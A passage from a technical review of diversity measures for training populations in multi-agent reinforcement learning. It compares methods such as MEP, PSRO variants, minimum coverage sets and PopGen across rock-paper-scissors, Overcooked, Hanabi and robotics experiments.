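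Response diversity is measured from each policy's row of payoffs against a set of opponents. Against rock, paper and scissors, the rock policy's row is (0, −1, 1), paper's is (1, 0, −1) and scissors' is (−1, 1, 0). Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all weighted averages of a population's rows its empirical gamescape. Liu, Jia and colleagues reward a new policy for the squared distance from its row to the nearest point of the gamescape. If the population contains only rock and paper, scissors gets a reward of 4.5, because the nearest point is (½, −½, 0). Once scissors is in the population, a policy that plays scissors differently but has the same payoffs gets 0.

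### One formula for several measures

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, bring many such measures under one formula. They describe each policy by a list of numbers, such as its payoff row, and build a matrix of the similarities between every pair of policies. They then compute the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which show in how many independent directions the policies vary and by how much, and define

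diversity = Σ f(λ),

where f is an increasing function. Different choices of f give different measures from earlier papers.

With the dot product as the similarity, the three rows of rock-paper-scissors have eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0, since their payoffs vary in only two directions. If f(λ) = λ, the total is 6, which is the sum of the rows' squared lengths and ignores how similar they are. A function that levels off gives more credit for a new direction than for a larger spread in an old one. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) uses f(λ) = λ/(1 + λ), which makes the total the expected size of a random subset of the population, drawn so that similar policies seldom appear together. Here the total is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Adding left-handed scissors as a fourth row, with the same three opponents, raises it slightly to 1.58, even though the new policy adds nothing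 to what the population can do.

Liu, Yu and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show how an earlier payoff measure, from Balduzzi and colleagues, can fail. The variant adds a fourth action, X, which earns 0.4 against each of the others. The earlier method encourages variety by training each policy against the members of the population it beats or ties. The rock policy therefore trains against rock and scissors, where rock earns 0.5 on average and X earns 0.4, so rock remains the better choice. The same holds for paper and scissors, and the population never adds X. Ordinary PSRO would find X immediately, because it responds to an even mixture of all three policies, against which X earns 0.4 and every other action earns 0.

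The unified measure has two main guarantees. Fictitious play with the diversity bonus converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but only if the weight of the bonus shrinks to zero. In PSRO, adding a policy trained with the bonus enlarges the gamescape, in the sense that the new gamescape contains the old one. This is true of any added policy if the opponents stay the same. The method also needs a lot of computation with more than two players, so Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly study two-player games.

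### Policy hull and population exploitability

Whether a larger gamescape makes a population stronger depends on how strength is defined. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses population exploitability, which measures how well a player could do against the strongest possible opponent using only members of the population. It is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture in the population's policy hull, the set of all mixtures of its members. A mixture draws one member before the game and keeps it to the end.

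The table follows PSRO through rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock for both players. Exploitability here is the most that an opponent can win per round.

| Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | always paper | 1 | ⅓ |
| Rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | 0 |

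In the second row, paper is the equilibrium because it beats rock, the only other member, but scissors beats paper every time. The population can do better by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Scissors then wins ⅔ of the rounds and loses ⅓, and paper wins ⅓ and ties the rest, so no opponent gains more than ⅓ per round on average. Adding paper therefore makes the population stronger, although the exploitability of its equilibrium stays the same.

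Population exploitability is a minimum over the mixtures in the policy hull, so enlarging the hull can never raise it. It reaches zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium policy for each player.

Population entropy does not have this property, because it is the same for specialists as for players who all choose uniformly. In the game with two kinds of scissors, four specialists who each always play a different action have a population exploitability of 0, because their hull contains every policy in the game. Four uniform players have a population exploitability of 0.25.

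### Why a larger gamescape can be the wrong choice

The theorem of Yao and colleagues on gamescapes is that enlarging one is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing population exploitability. Their proof is a counterexample in which one player, the learner, has the three usual actions and a strong version of each. The strong version differs from the ordinary one only in that it beats the ordinary action of the same name instead of tying with it. The opponent has only the ordinary actions. The learner's payoffs are:

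| Learner's action | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner's population contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The opponent's contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The learner can add one of two policies.

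The first is strong scissors, which has the same payoffs as ordinary scissors against the opponent's population, so it doesn't enlarge the gamescape. The second is an even mixture of rock and strong rock, which earns ½ against rock and −1 against paper. These payoffs add up to −½, while each existing member's payoffs against rock and paper add up to at least 0, so the second policy lies outside the gamescape. A method that enlarges the gamescape would add it.

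The better choice is the one that lets the learner guarantee a higher payoff against any opponent. With the original three members, the learner can guarantee 0.2 a round by playing scissors and strong rock 40% of the time each and strong paper 20%. Adding the mixture of rock and strong rock does not raise this guarantee, because strong rock does at least as well as the mixture against every action. Adding strong scissors raises it to ⅓, because the learner can then play the three strong actions equally often.

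When the players have different options, population exploitability is the average of what the two could gain by switching to best responses. It starts at 0.4. Adding the policy that enlarges the gamescape leaves exploitability unchanged, while adding the one that doesn't lowers it to ⅓. Adding a policy can never make a population weaker, but choosing the one that enlarges the gamescape can leave the population weaker than choosing the other would.

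The gamescape is misleading because it depends on the available opponents. Strong scissors does better than ordinary scissors only against scissors, which the opponent's population never plays, so the payoffs don't show this advantage. Yao and colleagues add that rewarding unusual payoffs can encourage a player to lose on purpose.

### Rewarding distance from the hull

Yao and colleagues therefore reward a new policy for its distance from the policy hull. In each round of PSRO, the new policy π maximises

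payoff against the opponent's mixture + λ × min over ρ in the hull of E[KL(π(·|s)‖ρ(·|s))],

where λ is the weight of the bonus. The average is over the states that π reaches when playing against a chosen opponent. The bonus is zero for any policy that the population can already produce by mixing its members.

MEP's bonus also contains a KL divergence, since a member's expected bonus is its own entropy plus its divergence from the mean policy, as derived earlier. The two bonuses differ even in a single round. The table shows both unweighted bonuses for a third policy, with the same population as before, a rock player (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a paper player (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

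| Third policy | Distance from the hull | Expected entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the rock player | 0 | 0.949 |
| The mean policy itself | 0 | 0.949 |
| Uniform | 0.201 | 1.300 |
| Scissors player (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.363 | 2.002 |
| Always scissors | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Both bonuses favour scissors, but only the entropy bonus pays for a copy of an existing member.

In longer games, the hull also avoids the problem with averaging policies state by state. In the maze with two forks, MEP gives a new member that turns left and then right the same bonus as a copy of the left-turner or the right-turner. The hull contains only mixtures of left-left and right-right, so the left-right route is infinitely far from it. This works because Yao and colleagues represent a policy by the probability that it plays each whole sequence of its own actions, which makes averaging two policies the same as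 drawing one of them before the game.

One weakness of the bonus is that, like population diversity, it has no upper limit. Finding the nearest mixture is a hard optimisation, so in practice Yao and colleagues sample mixtures and take the smallest distance among them, which can overstate how new a policy is. They also write that each addition strictly enlarges the hull and so reduces population exploitability, but their monotonicity result shows only that exploitability does not rise. In the counterexample, the mixture of rock and strong rock lies outside the hull because no existing member plays ordinary rock, yet adding it leaves population exploitability at 0.4.

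Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that the difficulty does not come only from the choice of bonus. For every rule that picks the mixture in step 2 from the payoff table alone, and every number N, they construct a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add all N. In some of these games, a rule with access to all the payoffs would need at most two more rounds than the number of strategies in the equilibrium. The payoff table covers only existing members, so it lacks the most important information, which is how they do against strategies outside the population.

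Their method trains responses to many different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each one, and adds the response with the lowest estimate. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, it reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.149 for the best variant of the method with the hull bonus. Compared with PSRO using the same rule in step 2, the hull bonus gave worse populations early in training under all four rules tested, and better ones at the end under three.

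### Populations for playing and populations for training

A population can have low population exploitability and still be bad for training a separate agent. A single uniform rock-paper-scissors player has zero population exploitability, but an agent that trains against it might end up always playing rock. A population of the three pure strategies also has zero population exploitability, but an agent that maximises its worst score against them has to play each action a third of the time.

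Balduzzi and colleagues make the related point that a population of pure specialists can exploit weak opponents better than a population of mixed players, even when both populations contain the equilibrium and are equally safe. The paper player with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) earns 0.7 a round from an opponent who always plays rock, while a pure paper player earns 1. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium may not generalise to parts of the game that equilibrium players never reach. They therefore give every member of the population some minimum probability of appearing as an opponent.

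In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) argue that equilibrium play is safe but wasteful, since real opponents, especially people, often play far from equilibrium. They train one network to best-respond to any mixture of opponents in a population, given that mixture as input. At test time, a user can enter a belief about the opponent or give every member of the population equal weight. MEP's second stage resembles the equal-weight case when it draws partners evenly. For such an agent, the useful opponents are those that require different responses.

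### The minimum coverage set

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) formalise this idea for cooperative games in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. They group partners by the best response they share and put one partner from each group into the training population, so that the final agent has a reason to learn every response it may need.

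The definition also applies to opponents, where it leads to very different policies from a search for an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one of always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors is a best response to any given opponent, so those three policies form a minimum coverage set. The equilibrium policy, which plays all three moves with equal probability, is not in the set because it is a best response only to a uniform opponent, against whom every other policy does equally well.

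A small cooperative game shows how covering responses differs from covering actions. A cook holding a hot dish can pass it or keep it. The partner can be ready on the left, ready on the right, or away. Both cooks get the same points:

| Agent's action | Partner ready on the left | Partner ready on the right | Partner away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 10 | −90 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two partners can act differently but need the same response. For example, one may always be ready on the left and the other always ready on the right. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is ln 2, the maximum, but the agent should pass whichever partner it has.

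Two other partners act almost alike but need different responses. One is ready on the left 95% of the time and away 5%, so passing earns 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 points on average. The other is ready on the left 85% of the time and away 15%. Passing to this partner loses 5 points on average, so the agent should keep the dish. The KL divergence from the first to the second is only 0.051.

Population entropy is higher for the first pair (0.693), which teaches one response, than for the second (0.325), which requires two, so it ranks them the wrong way round for this purpose. The minimum coverage set has two members, always pass and always keep, although the partner has three actions. Three specialists who each always take a different action cover both responses. Three partners who act at random are ready only two thirds of the time, so they all teach the agent to keep the dish. Both populations have the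 same entropy, ln 3.

Behaviour still matters because the agent uses it to tell which partner it has. With the partners who are ready 95% and 85% of the time, each round provides about 0.05 to 0.07 nats of evidence, so the agent needs roughly 40 to 60 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which partner it has. Payoffs determine which responses the agent must know, but it can choose the right one faster when its partners behave more differently.

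### Finding partners that need different responses

Adversarial diversity is an earlier approach to finding such partners. It trains pairs of policies, each made up of an agent and its intended partner, to score highly together and badly with members of other pairs. Rahman and colleagues identify two problems. The first is sabotage, in which a partner lowers its score with outsiders by deliberately failing whenever the other player departs from the expected moves. Such a partner is the cooperative counterpart of an opponent that loses on purpose to produce unusual payoffs. An agent later trained with this partner can learn to work with it only by stumbling on the right sequence of moves.

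The second problem is that the method can miss a necessary response. Rahman and colleagues use a game in which each player chooses A, B or C:

| Agent's action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to each action is the same action, so the minimum coverage set has three members. Suppose a designer wants three pairs of policies and scores them by their total return with their intended partners, minus a fixed weight times their total return when members of different pairs play together. Pairs that play A, B and C earn 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 with their intended partners and a total of 16 across the six possible swaps. Pairs that play A, B and B also earn 22 with their intended partners, but only 12 across the swaps, because A and B earn nothing together. The set with a redundant copy of B therefore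 scores higher than the set with C at every positive weight. Both of the adversarial methods that Rahman and colleagues tested found only two of the three responses.

Their own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the penalty with constraints. It maximises the total return of the intended pairs, but each pair must earn more, by at least a small margin, than either member would earn with a member of another pair. Three pairs that play A, B and C respectively satisfy this, since playing C earns 6 with a partner who plays C and only 4 with one who plays A or B. Two pairs that both play B violate it, since their returns stay the same when they swap partners. During training, the method raises the penalty on a constraint while the pairs violate it and lowers the penalty once they satisfy the constraint. Each constraint has its own penalty, so the designer doesn't have to find one weight that suits all of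 them.

L-BRDiv found all three responses in this game. It was also the only method to find all four in a grid game where two agents' payoffs depend on which corners they reach. In a foraging game, where the set consists of the six orders of collecting three objects, it found five in three runs and four in the other. In three of the four games, an agent trained with L-BRDiv's partners did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the other methods' partners.

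The game with A, B and C also shows that a population can cover every action without covering every best response. Suppose the partner can choose only A or B. A population with one partner who always plays A and one who always plays B covers both actions and has the maximum population entropy. But the best response to a partner who plays A 36% of the time and B 64% is a third action, C, which earns 4 whatever the partner does, while A earns 3.6 on average and B earns 3.84.

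That third response gains only 0.16 points, yet the definition of a coverage set gives every response the same importance, however little it gains over the next best and however rarely the agent needs it. In the passing game, partners who are ready 91% and 89% of the time need different responses, but choosing the wrong one lowers the average payoff by only 1 point, whereas passing to a partner who is always away lowers it by 90. A minimum coverage set may also be very large. When a game has finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies are enough to form a coverage set, but even a small game can have millions of them. L-BRDiv therefore searches for a fixed number of responses that the designer chooses in advance, and the method does not show how many it has missed.

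## Later experiments with unfamiliar partners

Zhao and colleagues compared methods in Overcooked with one cloned partner per kitchen. Other groups have since run MEP as a baseline for their own methods, with more partners and in other games. They had good reason to tune their own methods more carefully than MEP, so it is only weak evidence against MEP that it scored lower than those methods. MEP's results against the other baselines are more informative, because these groups had no stake in those comparisons.

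### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues object that a reward for varied actions or trajectories counts two cooks as diverse if they take different routes through a kitchen, even when both only carry onions and so need the same help from the final agent. Their method, PopGen, uses a language model to write descriptions of different ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. It produces more descriptions than it needs and keeps the best. The language model then turns each remaining description into a program that plays the game. A model that can read images checks screenshots to see whether the program behaves as described, and the language model revises it if it doesn't.

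The final agent trained with four of these programs and, as in MEP, practised more with the partners it did badly with. The baselines were final agents trained on populations from MEP, Fictitious Co-Play, independent self-play runs and CoMeDi. CoMeDi adds members one at a time and rewards each new one for scoring badly with the existing member it is most compatible with.

Teiletche and colleagues used four games. In rendezvous, two agents earn 2 points if they go to the same one of four landmarks. In foraging, some food items are too heavy for one agent. In predator-prey, either agent can catch a rabbit for 0.5 points, but catching a stag, worth 2 points, requires both agents. The fourth game is a single Overcooked kitchen that gives points for each subtask. For each game, they scripted four test partners in advance, without using language models. In Overcooked, one partner only loads onions,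 and another loads onions and starts the pot. The other two only serve. One fetches a dish and delivers soup, and the other waits at the pot until the soup is ready.

| Game | Self-play population, average | MEP, average | PopGen, average | Self-play population, worst partner | MEP, worst partner | PopGen, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | 1.01 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
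| Foraging | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Predator-prey | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Overcooked | 63.4 | 33.8 | 120.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 31.2 |

MEP outperformed the self-play population by the widest margin in rendezvous, where the four landmarks are equally good and partners differ only in which one they prefer. A population entropy reward suits this kind of variety. Four independent self-play runs covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one experiment all four runs chose the same landmark.

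Overcooked requires partners who do different jobs. MEP's final agents loaded only 0.2 onions per episode, compared with 2.7 for PopGen's. With the two partners who only serve, MEP's agents scored about 2 points and PopGen's 53. Teiletche and colleagues found the same failure in agents trained with the self-play population. They attribute it to the population's members, which spent 80% of their subtask actions fetching and loading onions, so the final agent never had to load onions itself. Serving soup rounded to 0% of these actions for all 20 self-play policies they examined. Because these policies earned points for subtasks without finishing the job, they were poor partners as well as being similar to each other.

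The test's settings also put MEP at a disadvantage. In Overcooked, the test gave MEP four partners and an entropy weight of 0.005, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 15 partners, including early versions, and a weight of at least 0.01. In Zhao and colleagues' own kitchens, a weight of 0.005 gave an average population entropy of 0.970, slightly less than the 0.985 they got with no entropy reward. The Overcooked result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger entropy reward could do.

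PopGen's scores vary greatly from run to run. Its worst-partner score in Overcooked was 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. Two runs at 78 points and three at zero would give almost the same figures. The 29-point lead over MEP is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Of the four games, only predator-prey shows a clear gap in worst-partner scores. PopGen's average in Overcooked also depends on one test partner, the cook who loads onions and starts the pot, with whom it scored 341. With the other three partners it averaged 47 points, while CoMeDi averaged 88.

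Teiletche and colleagues chose the test partners, and most of the Overcooked ones refuse to do part of the work. A short description captures this kind of difference well, so the test favours a population built from descriptions. It is still a fair test of whether a final agent can do the work its partner leaves undone, which some people will need it to do.

In a separate experiment, the language model wrote a reward function for each description, which was then used to train the partner with reinforcement learning. These partners behaved as described in 43% of the judged episodes, compared with 66% for partners written as programs, and the final agents trained with them scored lower in all four games.

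### Entropy and population size in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell one another what to play. The maximum score is 25. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a population whose members share most of one network but each have a small separate output module, so a large population fits in little memory.

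Hui and colleagues measure diversity as the mutual information between a member's identity and its action, given what the member has seen. When all members are equally common, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the part of population entropy that comes from differences between members. Apart from exploration, their agents always take the action they value most, so each agent's own entropy is zero and the measure equals population entropy. Always picking the highest-valued action gives no gradient to learn from, so as a substitute, training lowers the value that the other members give to an action when one member takes it.

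Their main comparison imposed a memory limit under which MEP could train only one member. MEP scored 6.69 in five-player Hanabi and their method scored 11.39, but a single member has no others to differ from, so the result is evidence about memory use, not about entropy. They also ran MEP and trajectory diversity inside their shared network, which makes the populations the same size. The table shows five-player scores with 40 unfamiliar agents from four self-play methods.

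| Members | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory diversity | 3.71 | 8.38 | 9.86 | 9.01 |
| MEP | 7.08 | 8.84 | 10.48 | 8.25 |
| Mutual information | 6.18 | 11.35 | 11.39 | 9.10 |

Every method did better with eight population members than with two, and worse with 15 than with eight. In two-player Hanabi with five members, MEP scored 15.64 and the mutual information method 15.95, with standard errors of about 3, while plain self-play scored 7.68. Using a population mattered far more than the choice between these two diversity measures.

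Hui and colleagues then varied the weight on their diversity term. At zero, any two members almost always chose the same action in the same situation, and the final agent did well in training but badly with unfamiliar partners. The members differed at a weight of 1. At 10, they differed no more than at 1 but scored worse when playing with themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, too large a weight apparently made members act at random. Acting at random does not increase mutual information, so the lower scores in Hui and colleagues' experiments probably came from members avoiding good actions because others had taken them.

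### Whether a more diverse population cooperates better

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tried to build a more diverse population than anyone else's and found that it made cooperation worse. Their paper appears in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They divided ways of playing Overcooked into 1,000 cells, according to how many onions and dishes a cook picked up and how many ingredients went into pots. They then used a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for the best solution of each kind, to find the highest-scoring team in every cell. The algorithm started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network.

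Hedayatian and colleagues trained final agents on this population and on four others, then averaged the results over six kitchens. One of the four came from the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which gives each partner randomly weighted rewards for subtasks. The table's first column of figures shows how much a population's members differ in the subtasks they complete, and the second shows how much they differ in score.

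| Population | Spread of subtasks | Variance in skill | Cost of swapping partners | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory diversity | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Random subtask rewards | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The final score has a rank correlation of −0.4 with the spread of subtasks and 0.3 with skill variance. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that the diversity of a training population does not indicate how well the final agent will cooperate.

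They propose that a good population instead teaches the final agent to infer what kind of partner it has. To measure this, they had the final agent play half an episode with one training partner and the other half with a second, and compared the score with that of a full episode with the first. An agent that has adapted to its partner should score lower after the swap. Because they averaged over all pairs, differences in skill between the two partners largely cancel. Swapping did not lower the score of the agent trained with the quality-diversity population, which suggests that it had learned to play the same way with everyone. The rank correlation between the drop in score from swapping and the final score is 0.7.

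The explanation is plausible, but five populations are too few to establish it. A rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs in about 12% of random orderings of five items. The negative correlation for subtasks also depends on the quality-diversity population, and becomes 0.2 when that population is excluded. That population also differed from the others in skill. Its members had similar scores, while the other methods supplied both weak and strong partners, except for the random-reward method, which relied on varied goals. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play did much worse without weak partners, so the lack of weak partners could account for some of the damage.

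Hedayatian and colleagues took their test partners from a benchmark whose partners learn from random combinations of subtask rewards. The winning population learns in much the same way, so it may have won because it resembled the test partners. MEP had the narrowest spread of subtasks and came second.

PopGen's scaling experiment gave the opposite result. Teiletche and colleagues trained each Overcooked agent with eight partners, which were copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct programs, so the pool's variety changed while its size stayed constant. They measured variety by the distance between text embeddings of the descriptions, which rose from 0 for one program to 0.51 for four and then levelled off. With one or two distinct programs, every final agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-partner score rose to as much as 39, and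 adding the fourth program raised the average score by 34%.

The two findings are compatible if Overcooked has only a few jobs that a final agent must learn to take over. The first few partners each leave a different job undone. Later ones mostly differ in how many onions they carry, which changes the spread of subtasks but not what the final agent should do. Rahman and colleagues formalise this difference between covering behaviours and covering best responses.

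### Predictable and unpredictable partners

*Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* builds a pool of training partners that vary in how predictable they are. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024) save policies at many points during self-play training, and an observer network learns to predict each policy's next action. A policy's predictability is the negative of the observer's average cross-entropy, which would equal the negative of the policy's entropy if the observer were perfect. MEP rewards entropy, whereas this method keeps policies from across the range of predictability. When the pool is full, it discards the oldest policy from the most crowded part of that range.

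Later experiments in two kitchens used a model cloned from human play as the partner. The best version of the agent, which predicts the partner's intentions as well as its actions, scored 276.8 in Asymmetric Advantages and 114.4 in Coordination Ring, compared with 240.7 and 103.9 for MEP. A version that predicts only actions did better than MEP in Asymmetric Advantages (260.9) and about the same in Coordination Ring (102.8).

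Nguyen and colleagues also trained final agents on pools of only untrained, unpredictable policies or only fully trained ones. The untrained pool produced the worst agents despite its very high population entropy, so a pool can have high entropy without giving useful practice. Agents trained with policies of varied predictability did better with random partners than agents trained only with fully trained ones.

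However, the policies in the pool with varied predictability were also more skilled than those in the rival pools. Of its 36 policies, 31 came from the middle or late stages of training, compared with 24 for Fictitious Co-Play. The experiments do not separate the benefit of varied predictability from the benefit of practising less with partners who achieve nothing.

### Whether the final agent can use the variety

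A varied population helps only if the final agent learns to treat its members differently. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16-round signalling game to show how an agent can fail to learn this. In each round, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. The receiver sees the letter and either guesses the number, earning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0 points. The receiver then learns the true number.

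Each sender has one of 24 private one-to-one codes. If the numbers are random, a receiver with a memory can pass when it sees a new letter and guess correctly whenever that letter comes up again. After three different letters it knows the whole code, so it passes only three times and earns about 13 of the 16 points with any sender, including one whose code it has never seen. If the receiver ignores the history and all the codes are equally common, it can do no better than pass every time and earn nothing.

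Ni and colleagues used MEP to produce a pool of senders and trained one receiver with all of them. With a small pool, this worked as well as their own method. With larger pools, the receiver settled on a fixed policy. A fixed policy that works moderately well is easy to learn, and training tends to stop there even though a better, adaptive policy exists.

Their alternative first groups the partners by how well they score with one another and trains a specialist for each group. During play, one network predicts the intentions of partners in general, and each of the others predicts the intentions of partners in one group. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's, measured by KL divergence. Until it has seen enough of its partner, it uses a specialist chosen at random.

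With ten training partners, a group of specialists did at least as well as a single final agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the agents saw everything, and in all seven when they saw only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the group of specialists improved more. The failure was therefore milder in Overcooked than in the signalling game. Training and test partners learned from the same kind of randomly shaped rewards, so the specialists had already practised with similar partners.

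These results suggest that an agent's ability to adapt limits its performance once the population contains the necessary partners, but can't make up for missing ones. PopGen's final agents had a memory, yet those trained with only one or two distinct partners still failed with some cooks, probably because no training partner had ever left them the job they needed to do with those cooks. Zhao and colleagues' final agent has no memory, so it could not have solved the signalling game however good its population was.

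Varying the environment can also widen training. Cross-Environment Cooperation, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains an agent by self-play across many automatically generated kitchens, with no partner population. This is meant to keep the agent from memorising a routine for one kitchen, so that it learns general rules of cooperation. An earlier attempt to vary both partners and kitchens performed badly with standard models, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Like the signalling game, this suggests that training can include more variety than an ordinary final agent can learn to handle.

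### Why the results differ

How MEP ranks depends on the test partners. The table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play for each Overcooked test above that includes both. It also covers a test from *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) that uses language models as partners. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test partners | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cooks with one role each (Teiletche and colleagues) | 33.8 | 40.5 |
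| Scripted cooks with strong preferences (Nguyen and colleagues) | 260.0 | 277.8 |
| Self-play agents, Asymmetric Advantages (Nguyen and colleagues) | 273.6 | 271.3 |
| Cloned human, Asymmetric Advantages (Nguyen and colleagues) | 240.7 | 229.3 |
| Cloned human, Coordination Ring (Nguyen and colleagues) | 103.9 | 88.5 |
| Agents with random subtask rewards (Hedayatian and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
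| Language models with assigned personalities (*Beyond Partner Diversity*) | 133.7 | 110.6 |

MEP did better with learned partners and language models, and worse with scripted ones. This pattern is tentative, because several of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. It fits the earlier calculation that a small entropy bonus can't make up for the reward lost when a soup isn't delivered. The population helps with partners who play sensibly in an unfamiliar style, but it doesn't include partners who refuse to serve soup.

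The last row comes from a test in which GPT-5-mini played as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner. The method proposed in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, which steers the team by influencing its partners, averaged 186.9 and beat MEP in 13 of 18 combinations of personality, layout and team size. GAMMA, which draws partners from a generative model, averaged 158.6. Language models are cheap test partners, but it is uncertain how closely they resemble people. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) compared two language models with 30 people in a game based on Stag Hunt. Prompts could shift the models between cautious and risky play, much as people vary, but the models did not fully match people's ability to adapt.

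A high score with unfamiliar agents can be misleading if those agents all come from one method. In two-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues tested off-belief learning, a method that uses no population. It scored 23.8 with agents from other runs of the same method and 3.8 with the 40 agents from self-play methods. The corresponding scores for MEP were 20.1 and 15.6.

The amount of training also differs widely. Each of PopGen's final agents trained for 4 million steps in Overcooked, while Hedayatian and colleagues trained theirs for 50 million. When the number of steps is fixed, adding partners leaves less practice with each one. An agent that splits 4 million steps evenly among eight partners plays about 1,250 episodes with each. This may be why scores in Hanabi fell at 15 members, since Hui and colleagues trained every population for the same number of epochs. If so, the best population size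 would be larger with more training.

Finally, in some games agents gain little from varied partners. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how strongly a co-player's choice of policy affects an agent's reward. They used four payoff tables, including Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, on four maps each, and trained agents by self-play or in populations of three or five. The more influence co-players had on a map, the more a larger population helped. The correlations for the payoff tables were between 0.86 and 0.99, though each rests on only four maps. In Chicken, each increase in population size added an average of 4.9 points on a large open map and 0.08 on a map of the same size with obstacles.

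Chen and colleagues then gave larger populations to the maps with more influence and smaller ones to the rest. For the same total of 120 million training steps, this did significantly better than an even split in three of the four games. That total excludes the 30 million steps used to measure influence, although an estimate that took only 10 million steps gave similar results.

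## Experiments with unfamiliar opponents

Unlike an unfamiliar partner, an opponent has a reason to look for an agent's weaknesses. In some experiments with opponents, researchers therefore freeze the final agent and train a new opponent specifically to beat it. The Overcooked studies do not include this test.

### Larger populations without a diversity reward

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary disturbed them. At every step the adversary added its own action to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's strength, and its reward was the negative of the robot's.

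They explain the weakness of a single adversary with a robot walking east in a wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north all the time, which may make it unstable once the wind stops. If the adversary picks north or south at random at every step, the gusts roughly cancel. Over 100 steps, random gusts of strength 1 typically produce a net push of about 10, compared with 100 for a steady wind. Two adversaries, one always blowing from the north and the other always from the south, have the same mean policy as the random adversary and so the same population entropy. However, only the two steady adversaries prepare the robot for a strong wind from either side.

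Vinitsky and colleagues trained each robot with several adversaries and drew one at random for each episode. They added no diversity reward, so the adversaries differed only because of their random starting weights and noise in training. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but far worse against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. The table shows average rewards when the researchers changed the friction of individual body parts.

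| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Only the Hopper gained a lot. In a separate test with up to eleven adversaries, its reward peaked with three and then began to fall. The total amount of training was fixed, so each extra adversary left less training for the others. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline but did not test it.

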